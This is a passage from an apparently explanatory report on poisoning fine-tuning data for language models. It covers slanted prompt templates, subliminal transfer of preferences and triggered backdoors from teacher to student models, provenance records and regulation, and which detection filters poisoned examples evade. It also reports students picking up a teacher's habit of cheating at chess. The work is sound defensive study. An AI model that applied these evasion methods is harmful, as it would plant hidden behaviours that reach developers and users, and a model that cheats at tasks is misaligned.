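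The researchers added 100 such pairs to 5,040 benign ones, about 2% of the total. Without the poisoned pairs, Qwen2.5-14B reproduced 2.38% of its training questions almost word for word. With them, the share rose to 8.44%, and 50 poisoned pairs worked just as well in another run. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same math data, the share rose only from 2.31% to 2.77%. Performance on the intended task changed little, so a developer who tested only that would have had no warning.

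They then checked whether screening would have caught the 100 pairs. They ran each of three anomaly detectors, which look for text that differs from the rest, on the requests alone, the responses alone, and whole pairs, and set them to flag the most unusual 2%. In a tenth setting, a language model judged whether each pair fitted the task, answered the request, and respected safety and privacy. Half of the ten settings found no poisoned examples. The table gives the best result for each method.

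| Method | Text it examined | Detection rate | Share of flagged items that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD (anomaly detector) | Responses | 38.8% | 36.9% |
| DATE (anomaly detector) | Requests | 40.0% | 2.0% |
| SIK (anomaly detector) | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Language model as judge | Whole pairs | 4.1% | 1.7% |

About 2% of the pairs were poisoned, so if a method flagged pairs at random, about 2% of those it flagged would be poisoned. Only CVDD clearly did better than that. Even its best setting missed three in five poisoned pairs, and most of the pairs it flagged were clean.

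DATE's 40% is less impressive than it looks. The researchers removed duplicate texts before the test, and the poisoned requests all followed one template, so few distinct requests would have remained. The published figures are consistent with two hits among five requests. If so, counting repeated requests might have exposed the poison, although it would also have flagged some legitimate repetition.

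The judge missed the poisoned pairs for a different reason. Each pair was a polite request with a sensible, harmless response, so it met every criterion. The quality filter that Yan and colleagues tried on their politically slanted examples did much better, because a slanted answer is usually also slightly worse.

### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) discusses the threat to coding agents from poisoned datasets and model checkpoints, which can trigger remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. Microsoft presents this as research into what such attacks can do, and its summary mentions no victim. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* also describes a possible attack, in which someone contributes poisoned examples to an open-source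 dataset that developers trust.

Gmail and Tay are real cases of data poisoning, but neither involved a standing instruction in an instruction-tuning dataset. In the language model experiments described so far, the researchers planted the poison themselves. Those experiments show that the attack works, but they don't measure how often anyone tries it. The lack of a known case is weak evidence of safety, since most users would mistake the effects of a successful standing instruction for an ordinary opinion or error.

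### Data written by models

When a model writes the data, the developer typically puts each of a set of seed tasks into a prompt template. A teacher model responds, a filter discards unsuitable responses, and a student model trains on the rest. An attacker could interfere at any step, but interference at some steps affects more of the dataset than at others.

| Step | What it determines | What a compromise can reach |
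|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks | The subjects and wording of the requests | The requests that come from the altered seeds |
| Prompt template | The fixed text that the teacher receives with each request | Every response |
| Teacher | The content and style of the responses | Every response |
| Filter | Which pairs stay in the dataset | The whole selection, although the filter writes nothing |

A compromised template is the simplest way to produce the kind of data that Yan and colleagues describe. Someone adds a sentence such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively" to the template, the teacher model follows it, and the developer saves only the request and the response. The added sentence is in the prompt for every response, but it slants only the responses to requests about Biden. Alpaca has so few such requests that the attack might fail on a dataset of that size and mix, though it could work on a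 much larger one.

A teacher can also have a hidden behavior that its owner doesn't know about. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that a backdoor planted in pretraining text remained after the researchers used a clean pipeline to turn the model into an agent. If the teacher is an agent that browses the web to collect examples, a hostile web page can also cause it to take a harmful action, which the pipeline may save as an example for the student to imitate.

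*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects examples from existing data by how well they agree with a teacher that has been given a biased prompt. Someone who controls a dataset's filter may therefore be able to steer a student model without writing any examples, only by choosing which existing ones to keep.

### Traits the data never mentions

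A biased teacher model can affect a student model trained on its responses, even when those responses have nothing to do with the bias. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. They told the teacher in a system prompt (fixed text before the conversation) that it loved a certain animal and thought about it all the time, then had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They threw away every response that contained anything except numbers and separators, kept 10,000 examples, and trained a student on them without the prompt about the animal. They then gave the student 50 different test prompts about its preferences, 100 times each.

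Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Training it on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves raised the share to as much as 50.4% when both training and testing used Qwen's default system prompt.

Cloud and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation, which Tang and colleagues summarize. It assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose the bias has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. The teacher's output on any request then differs from the starting model's output by about J·d, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step that makes the student imitate the teacher moves the student's weights in the direction

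Jᵀ·J·d

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own movement d is

d · (Jᵀ·J·d) = |J·d|²

which is never negative. A small step of imitation therefore can't take the student away from the teacher's bias, and usually takes it closer, even if the request is only for more numbers. With different starting weights, the student has a different J, and most of the difference between the two models' outputs has nothing to do with the bias. The guarantee no longer holds, although transfer could still happen.

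The effect depends heavily on the training settings. Nief and colleagues found that it was weak when the LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, was too small or too large, and that it disappeared with full fine-tuning. But Tang and colleagues produced it with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model, so developers can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent it.

The system prompt also mattered. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same prompt, but in 0.9% when the prompt called it Qwen. The system prompt resembled a trigger, though nobody had chosen it as one. An auditor who tests a model without the system prompt used in training could miss the trait entirely.

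### Backdoors can pass through unrelated data

A preference for wolves is harmless and always active. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conditional rule could pass from teacher to student in the same way. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, which it did 95.5% of the time. They then had this teacher continue number sequences and trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 of these sequences, which contained no names or French.

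The three students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with a female name (range 15.0% to 38.8%), and never on prompts with a male name or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not seen in training.

These students had learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain far more information than the one token it outputs. Some developers train models this way, but an ordinary dataset file holds only text. When the researchers used text alone, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% at the end. In a related result, Clarke and colleagues' student learned from lists of numbers to answer Michael in German.

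Harmful habits passed from teacher to student more easily in another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues. They steered a teacher model to cheat at a chess task, again had it write number sequences, and trained student models on its token probabilities. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9% before this training. Students of teachers without the cheating habit did so in at most 7.3%.

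### How much does the shared base model matter?

Early results suggested that using a teacher from a different model family was a simple precaution. In Cloud and colleagues' work, the animal preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with the skill of counting letters. A Qwen student improved from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a skilled Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated requests, while a student from the Nemotron family stayed at its original level of under 10%.

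*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the condition by treating the teacher as a source of near-random noise. A bias changes the numbers in a way that depends on the network's details, so only a student with nearly the same internal structure can pick up the bias from the changed numbers.

Tang and colleagues then used small open models to vary, one at a time, what the teacher and student models had in common. They trained many students on number sequences from biased teachers and counted how many preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

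| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

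The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a base model, but sharing one makes a large difference with data of this kind. The effects between different models are mostly small, and in Pythia the strongest ones often appeared only after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. Sharing a base model mattered less when students learned from the teacher's token probabilities on text the students had written. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

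A teacher model can pass on more through ordinary language than through numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed teacher models to favor a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while answering Alpaca's general requests. Filters then removed responses that referred to the target or visibly favored it. Student models from other families still picked up the preference. After training on responses from a Gemma-3 teacher, Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers about its favorites and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%. Both figures were zero when the responses came from an unbiased teacher.

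Gemma-4, the student most closely related to that teacher by name, reached only 6% for Reagan. With Catholicism as the target, Gemma-4 and Llama reached about 40% and Qwen only 12%. Belonging to the same model family is thus a poor predictor of the risk when the data covers many subjects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* likewise identifies a broad range of requests as the condition for transfer across models, and instruction-tuning datasets nearly always contain such a range.

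### Many contributors or one teacher

A dishonest contributor is limited mainly by how many examples the project accepts. If a hypothetical project let each account submit at most 20 pairs and rejected half of them, an attacker would need five accounts to place 50 poisoned pairs and 25 accounts to place 250. Enlarging the dataset would help little, at least where the outcome depends on the number of poisoned pairs. Furukawa and Oprea found that a fixed number of poisoned pairs let an attacker extract similar amounts of data from fine-tuning sets of different sizes. Limiting submissions per account and checking that accounts belong to different people help restrict the number of poisoned pairs an attacker can place.

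In Draganov and colleagues' experiments, success in planting a hidden preference depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean pairs worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with a fixed trigger. A likely reason is that a response with no visible slant carries only a faint signal, which clean responses to similar requests counteract. If so, a stranger who contributes 50 pairs could not plant such a preference in a large dataset, but someone who controls the teacher model or its prompt could, because every response would carry the signal.

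A contributor's poisoned examples are a minority of the data and come from particular accounts on particular dates, so an auditor can sort the data by account and compare one group with the rest. If one teacher model wrote everything, any bias it has is the norm for the dataset and doesn't stand out. The auditor then needs an outside comparison, such as responses to the same requests from an unrelated model.

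A synthetic-data pipeline can be vetted more thoroughly than thousands of volunteers because it has only a few places to guard. One person can read the prompt template in a minute, and investigators can use a record of which model and prompt produced each file to decide where to look.

Many datasets are exposed in both ways. In logs from a hosted chatbot, strangers choose the requests and one model writes all the responses. A student model may also become the teacher of a later one. Hidden traits would probably weaken with each generation, since none of Dubiński and colleagues' students showed a trait as strongly as its teacher, but no experiment described here followed a trait through several generations.

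### Regenerating the responses with a trusted model

One remedy is to keep the requests, delete all the responses, and have a trusted model write new ones. This should work well against the standing instructions that Yan and colleagues studied, where the slant is in the responses to innocent requests. They came close to testing this remedy when they trained a comparison model on ordinary answers to the same kind of questions, and that model showed almost no slant against Biden.

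Regenerating responses helps less when the poison is in the request. In the attack by Xu and colleagues, the labels were already correct, so an accurate model would produce the same labels again, and the planted wording would still accompany only the label the attacker wanted. They did not test regeneration against their attack.

In Furukawa and Oprea's hosted-chatbot experiment, the provider's own trusted model wrote every response, so the attacker controlled only the requests. Those requests raised the share of training questions that Qwen2.5-14B leaked from 2.38% to 3.49%, compared with 8.44% when an attacker wrote both the requests and the responses. Having a trusted model write the responses removed most, but not all, of the added leakage in this case. A request can also contain text that manipulates the trusted model while it answers, so the requests need their own review.

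Paraphrasing responses is cheaper than regenerating them from the request alone, but much less reliable, because the rewriting model is given the old response and keeps its substance. In one example from Draganov and colleagues, a teacher model that favored the United Kingdom listed "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords." as things people forget for a party. The paraphrase replaced the British "bin liners" with "trash bags" but kept the same three items in the same order. Rewriting every response with another model did not consistently stop the preference from being passed on. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defenses, but regeneration from the request alone was not among them.

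The evidence is mixed on whether altering number sequences removes a hidden signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites earlier tests in which shuffling or paraphrasing the numbers destroyed it. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with a random one, preserving only the biased teacher's number frequencies. The Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and the OLMo models 5% to 36%. A developer would have to test a rewriting method on the particular student model before relying on it.

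Regenerating responses with a trusted model also reduces quality. Developers often pay people for examples because those people know something that current models don't, and replacing their responses would discard that knowledge. Regenerating only the suspicious responses would preserve more of it, but the developer would first have to identify them.

Above all, regeneration makes the trusted model the teacher for every example. Any hidden preference in that model can reach the whole dataset, and it passes to the student most easily if the two share a base model. Choosing an unrelated teacher lowers that risk, but a developer can't always tell which models are related because, as Furukawa and Oprea note, the base models behind proprietary systems are often unknown.

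## What can records of a dataset's origin prove?

A provenance record can support three claims about a dataset: that nobody has changed the file since its release, that a named party released it, and that each example has a known author or, for synthetic data, a known generator. Each claim needs different evidence, and all three can be true of a dataset that contains poisoned examples.

### Hashes, signatures and lineage

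A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit code for any file, and changing one comma produces an unrelated code. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. If a developer hashes a downloaded dataset and gets the published value, they therefore have the file that the publisher hashed. A training script can similarly pin a version by naming one exact release of the dataset, so that it won't load a later upload under the same name.

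A hash doesn't show who published the file. An intruder who replaces a dataset on a website can usually replace the hash posted beside it too. To make such a replacement detectable, the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature.

Lineage is a record, for each example, of the account or model that wrote it, the date, the prompt if a model was involved, and any later edits. No program can compute it from the finished file, so someone has to record it when the data comes in, and errors made then stay in the record. For instance, a contributor may have pasted in a chatbot's answers, and an account name does not prove who was using the account.

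Records of a dataset's origin can show who wrote each example and whether the file has changed, but not whether the examples are harmless. Suppose a company pays 40 annotators to write 10,000 pairs, and one of them writes 50 pairs with subtly hostile answers about a politician. The company records the author of every pair, hashes the finished file and signs it. When a customer downloads the file, the hash matches, the signature is valid, and the lineage record correctly attributes the 50 pairs to their author. A model trained on the file could still learn to speak badly of the politician.

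### When the data changes after publication

Hashes matter most for datasets that consist of links. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of web addresses of images with a caption for each. Developers have to download the images themselves, perhaps years after someone compiled the list. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that whoever buys an expired domain can put anything at the old addresses. They called this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the dataset and the people who download it later see different content.

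Control over 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost about $60. In one experiment, poisoning a much smaller share, 1,000 images or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Control becomes easier to buy as a dataset ages, but even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images.

To find out whether people still downloaded these old lists, the researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They searched for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

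Their remedy is to store a hash of each item beside its address. If xᵢ is the content that the maintainer saw and H is the hash function, the list includes

hᵢ = H(xᵢ)

A developer who later downloads content x′ᵢ from the same address keeps it only if H(x′ᵢ) = hᵢ. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six affected datasets added SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular download tool. Hashes help only if download scripts check them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the scripts people used to download those datasets never checked them.

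The check also discards a lot of harmless data. Of the 3.3 million images in the CC3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the 2018 originals. Websites often resize and recompress their images, which changes a cryptographic hash just as an attack would. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a malicious image that still passes.

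A hash can't reveal malicious content that was added before anyone computed the hash. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles on a known schedule. If someone makes a malicious edit just before the snapshot reaches an article, the edit stays in that snapshot even if an editor reverts it on the live site minutes later. Every copy of the snapshot would then contain the edit and still have the correct hash. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get such edits into 6.5% of English articles, although they expected rate limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. They propose holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. They estimate that editors make about 50% of their reversions within five minutes of the original edit, and 90% within a day.

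These defenses depend on an honest maintainer, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. A dishonest one could give a single customer a different version of the dataset and a matching hash. A public log of hashes, like those used for website certificates, would expose this because customers could check that they had all received the same version. Poison that the maintainer gave to everyone would still go undetected by this check.

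Instruction-tuning datasets are usually small enough to distribute whole (Alpaca is about 40 million characters), so expired links are less of a problem. The more likely danger is an altered copy under a familiar name. Pinning a version and checking its signed hash protects against this.

### Missing and wrong documentation

Lineage records are much rarer than hashes. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, including Alpaca, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT, which together contained 1,858 datasets. They traced each dataset's text sources, creators and licenses, and noted whether it included output from OpenAI's models.

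More than 70% of the licenses on GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licenses the team analyzed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's author had chosen, and the error often made the data look freer to use than it was. The team reduced the unspecified share to 30% by checking papers and original repositories. Much of the missing information therefore existed but had been lost as people repackaged the data.

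Companies have a legal reason to get licenses right, so if even licenses are lost when datasets are copied, details of who wrote what are probably lost too. A wrong license does not suggest that the dataset was poisoned, though. The audit would not identify a dishonest contributor either, because it lists the institutions behind each dataset and not the people who wrote individual pairs.

Developers have since begun to use these records. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used the initiative's tools to choose its question-answering and other task datasets, and excluded any written by a model. An auditor worried about hidden traits passed on by a teacher model could apply the same filter.

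Documentation on Hugging Face remains patchy. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites research in which only 27.6% of datasets had a license declared in machine-readable form. In another study it cites, 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

Tracing a dataset forward to the models trained on it is even harder. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that it listed a base model for 29.6% of them and any training dataset for 7.1%. If a popular dataset turned out to be poisoned, nobody could use this metadata to identify most of the models trained on it.

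### Standards, guidance and law

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing a dataset's files, structure and sources. *CroissantMiner* (2026) presents a way to extract and validate this metadata automatically, which could fill gaps that publishers leave. But extraction can only recover what someone wrote down, and a consistent description can still be false. An AI bill of materials, modeled on the component lists that companies keep for software products, names the datasets and base models that went into a system. A company that learns of a poisoned dataset can use it to look up which of its products are affected. Both kinds of record normally describe whole datasets, so an auditor who wants to know who wrote a particular instruction-response pair needs the project's own logs.

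The most specific security advice comes from the US National Security Agency. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, covers fine-tuning data explicitly. It recommends that developers:

- sign the original dataset, and have whoever revises it sign the revision;
- keep the history in a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite;
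- verify the database's certificate before each training run, and abort the run if the check fails.

A developer who did all this would know who changed what, and when. The NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free of known compromised data. An honest supplier who had overlooked 50 slanted answers could still sign it, because it covers only known problems. The guidance is advisory and carries no penalties.

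*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, is a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, including poisoning, and ways to mitigate them. It gives auditors and suppliers a common vocabulary for contracts and incident reports, but does not require anyone to keep records. NIST published this edition in March, posted a corrected file in April, and in June noted another error to fix in a future revision.

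The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, following the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning. Providers must state whether they trained on users' conversations with their models, and must name any model on the market that generated synthetic data for them. An auditor can use those names to check whether the teacher and student models might share a base model. Fines for violations can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

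However, the summaries are little help in finding planted examples. A provider has to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that type, such as text, used to train the model. Alpaca holds about 10 million tokens, at roughly four characters per token. It would pass the threshold only if the provider had used less than about 340 million tokens of public text in total, and large models train on trillions. A company that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to count as its provider reports only the data used for the modification, so a small dataset could pass the threshold there. Even then, the European Commission does not require the exact mix of sources, and the template has no field for hashes or individual contributors. The template mainly serves people who want to enforce rights such as copyright.

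The obligation to publish a summary of training content took effect in August 2025, but *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by January 12, 2026. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on August 2, 2026. That month, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers named Common Crawl, a regularly updated archive of web pages, without stating which version they had used, so nobody outside the company can work out which pages the model saw. None of the providers had listed the websites they crawled themselves, although the template requires the main ones.

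By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but don't. The summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Haiku 5.5 each received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Some smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias, received top grades. Providers have until August 2027 to document models they released before the obligation began.

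The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) describes requests sent at the end of that month to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their security practices. The office is also reportedly looking into the training summaries.

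California also has a disclosure law, with similar results so far. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in general terms, without details of specific datasets.

### Comparing contributors

An auditor with access to a project's own logs can do much more, such as checking each account's contributions separately. Suppose 250 accounts each contributed 400 pairs to a dataset of 100,000, and one of them wrote 250 poisoned pairs and 150 clean ones. The poisoned pairs would make up 0.25% of the dataset but 62.5% of that account's contributions.

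Reading a few pairs from every account helps only modestly. The chance that three random pairs from the dishonest account are all clean is about 0.375³, or 5%, so reading three pairs per account gives about a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. That means reading 750 pairs, compared with about 1,200 if the reviewer picks them at random from the whole dataset.

The larger gain comes from combining the logs with an imperfect filter. A filter that flags 40% of poisoned pairs and 2% of clean ones would flag 100 poisoned pairs and 1,995 clean ones across the dataset. An auditor who deleted everything it flagged would lose those clean pairs and still leave 150 poisoned ones.

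Counting the flags by account gives a much clearer result. An honest account would have about 8 flags, with a standard deviation of

√(400 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 2.8

The dishonest account would have about 103, of which 100 come from its poisoned pairs and 3 from its clean ones. It would stand out even if the filter were much worse.

| Share of poisoned pairs that the filter flags | Expected flags in the dishonest account | Expected flags in an honest account | Difference in standard deviations |
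|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 103 | 8 | 34 |
| 10% | 28 | 8 | 7 |
| 5% | 15.5 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 2% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If the filter flags only 5% of poisoned pairs, the auditor still gets a short list, since only about two of the 249 honest accounts would also have 16 or more flags by chance. At 2%, the filter flags poisoned pairs no more often than clean ones, so counting each account's flags in the logs doesn't help. The language-model judge that Furukawa and Oprea tried on their poisoned pairs was about that weak.

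Real accounts vary more than this calculation assumes. Someone who writes only about medicine, or in a second language, may collect many flags for innocent reasons. An auditor should therefore read the account's pairs before drawing conclusions. At a minute per pair, this takes less than seven hours.

Meanwhile, the developer can quarantine the whole account. This removes all 250 poisoned pairs, including those that the filter missed and those that no reader would recognize. It also removes 150 clean pairs, or 0.15% of the clean data.

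The developer can also retrain the model without the account's 400 pairs and compare the two versions. Training on those pairs alone would be a weaker test, because models fully learn some rules, like the one Clarke and colleagues taught with bird names, only when the training set also contains clean data. Each version needs several training runs, since chance can change the result.

After an incident, the developer has seen the behavior but doesn't know which account caused it. The developer can retrain without the data from half of the accounts. If the behavior disappears, the source is probably in the half left out. If it persists, the source is in the half that remains. Halving the remaining candidates each time narrows 250 accounts to one in eight rounds, because 2⁸ is 256. This works only if a single account is responsible and removing half of the clean data doesn't change the behavior.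 Gradient-based methods can trace a behavior to training examples without repeated retraining, but their results are estimates.

Comparing accounts fails when the poisoned pairs are spread across many accounts, with only one or two from each. The auditor can then group accounts by registration date, payment details or upload batch and compare the groups in the same way. This is possible only if the project recorded those details when it received the data.

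## Which poisoned examples do text filters catch?

Comparing accounts requires a filter that flags poisoned pairs at least slightly more often than clean ones. Many datasets also have no record of accounts, which leaves the auditor with only the text. A text filter scores each pair and sets aside those beyond some threshold before anyone trains a model on the data. Every such filter depends on the poisoned pairs being visibly unusual in some way.

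| Filter | Signal it needs | Poison without that signal |
|---|---|---|
| Search for odd strings | A token that honest writers hardly ever use | Topic and task triggers, and fixed strings made of ordinary words |
| Word frequencies | A word much more common than in similar clean data | Topics and tasks that clean data already covers well |
| Perplexity | Text that a language model predicts poorly | Fluent text on any trigger topic |
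| Duplicate search | Nearly identical pairs | Pairs with varied wording |
| Topic counts | More examples on a subject than expected | Small additions to a common subject, and rules taught through other subjects |
| Quality rating | A response that answers its request badly | Flattery, and answers that are correct |
| Model looking for bias | A response that looks suspicious by itself | A slant that an honest writer might share |

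### Odd strings and word counts

A string search looks for random letters, rare fragments such as "cf" and invisible characters. It works well for these triggers because the model can learn them only if they appear in the training data. It misses triggers such as the name Michael or a question about a politician.

A frequency check also covers ordinary words. For each word w, it computes

r(w) = count of w in the suspect data / count of w in reference data

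and flags examples that contain words with a high ratio. Draganov and colleagues used a version that treats a reference count of zero as one, to avoid dividing by zero. They set the threshold so that it flagged 5% of Dolly, another instruction dataset, and confirmed that such checks stop standard poisoning attacks.

The check can expose a rule triggered by a task if the behavior leaves a particular string in the responses. Yan and colleagues planted a line in Python code that contained the word "pwned". The model that wrote their poisoned responses nearly always inserted the line when told to, so the word probably appears in about 500 of the 520 poisoned pairs and almost nowhere else. Their attack on Joe Biden is less obvious. Compared with the original Alpaca data, 520 poisoned pairs raise the number of instructions about him from 7 to about 527, a ratio of 75. With 26 poisoned pairs the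 ratio is only about 5, and two unpoisoned datasets can easily differ that much in how often they mention a particular city or product.

The planted content in *PoisonForge* also ranges from easy to hard to detect. When the rule required one specific word, the training responses printed it in capitals, so a case-sensitive word count would probably catch it. When the rule accepted any year, the ten poisoned poems shared no word that a count could flag. The benchmark did not test any filters.

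A developer can have a model reword all the data instead of searching it for the trigger string. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured which triggers survive rewording. They placed four kinds of trigger in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 write new training questions from the poisoned ones.

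| Trigger | Rewritten examples that still contained it |
|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 0% |
| Invisible characters | 0% to 0.8% |
| Parentheses in the labels of the answer options | 100% |
| AI as the subject of the question | 99.6% to 100% |

The rewriting models removed text that added nothing to the question but kept its subject and layout. After training on rewritten questions, a model still responded to each of the two surviving triggers at least 99.4% of the time. Rewriting removes odd strings without anyone having to know what they are, but like a search for such strings, it misses triggers that lie in a question's subject or layout.

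### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

which is the number e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. The filter flags texts with a high value.

A perplexity filter works best on short texts that contain a strange token. In an invented example, a request has 40 tokens with an average loss of 3, so its perplexity is about 20. Adding a token that the model gives a one-in-a-million probability adds 13.8 to the total loss and raises the perplexity to 26. Adding the same token to a 400-token request with the same average loss raises the perplexity only to 20.6.

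Fluent poisoned examples score as less suspicious than clean ones. Wu and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, to score poisoned and clean inputs from three datasets. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues ran a similar test on product review summaries with planted advertisements.

| Poisoned texts | Scoring model | Perplexity of clean texts | Perplexity of poisoned texts |
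|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with altered option labels | GPT-2 | 24.7 | 20.7 |
| Texts about AI, labeled negative | GPT-2 | 233.1 | 59.0 |
| Harmless requests about self-harm prevention or drug safety, answered with a refusal | GPT-2 | 92.4 | 34.8 |
| Review summaries with advertisements | Gemma2-27B | 14.1 | 7.8 |

The first three rows are medians and the last is an average. With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of clean texts, Wu and colleagues caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions and none of the poisoned examples in the other two datasets, fewer than they would have caught by picking 5% of the texts at random.

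They suggest that flagging unusually predictable texts might work better. It probably would on their data, because in the two datasets with topic triggers, the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean one in over 90% of random pairs. But the poisoned inputs in those datasets were chosen for their subject, with no trigger added. Their low perplexity probably comes from that subject, so the reversed filter would also remove clean texts about AI.

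The same weakness appears with reasoning traces, the steps a reasoning model writes out before its answer. *Thought-Transfer* (2026), by many of the researchers who ran the advertising test, reports that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones.

### Duplicates and topic counts

A search for near-duplicates catches an attacker who submits the same pair many times. It would have found little in the data of Yan and colleagues, who told ChatGPT to vary the verbs and phrasing when it wrote the poisoned requests. Auditors should still count duplicates before deleting them, because repetition can be a clue to poisoning, as it may have been in the crowdsourced screening test.

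Counting examples by topic detects repeated subjects rather than repeated wording. If unpoisoned data would contain about λ examples on a subject, chance alone makes the count vary by roughly √λ. Alpaca had 7 instructions about Biden, so the chance variation is about 2.6, and 26 more instructions would be ten times that. It had 131 on Python programming, so the variation is about 11, and 26 more would hardly stand out. However, the planted code rule needed about 260 pairs to have any effect, which is 23 times the variation.

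Clean examples on a topic weaken a planted rule, so an attack needs the fewest poisoned pairs on topics that clean data barely covers. This helps the auditor, because a few extra pairs are easiest to notice on those topics.

Nobody knows λ exactly. An honest project may have a surplus of political questions because it collected data in an election year, and with thousands of subjects to check, some will have high counts by chance. Auditors can use high counts to choose which examples to read first. In *PoisonForge*, counting examples by task would instead have revealed a suspiciously small group, because the training data had 50 examples of each of 20 ordinary tasks and only 10 of the poisoned one, though real collections are rarely so evenly divided.

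Counting the examples on each subject does not catch the poisoning if the examples that teach the rule have a different subject from the questions that trigger it. *Thought-Transfer* altered the reasoning in 10 organic chemistry examples out of 1,000. The trained model then recommended a particular VPN service in 69% of its answers to questions about online privacy. The chemistry questions were already in the dataset, so the number of examples on each subject did not change.

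### Rating the quality of each response

Yan and colleagues designed their filter around a weakness of their own attack. A response written to follow a hidden instruction should seem slightly odd to a rater who sees only the visible request.

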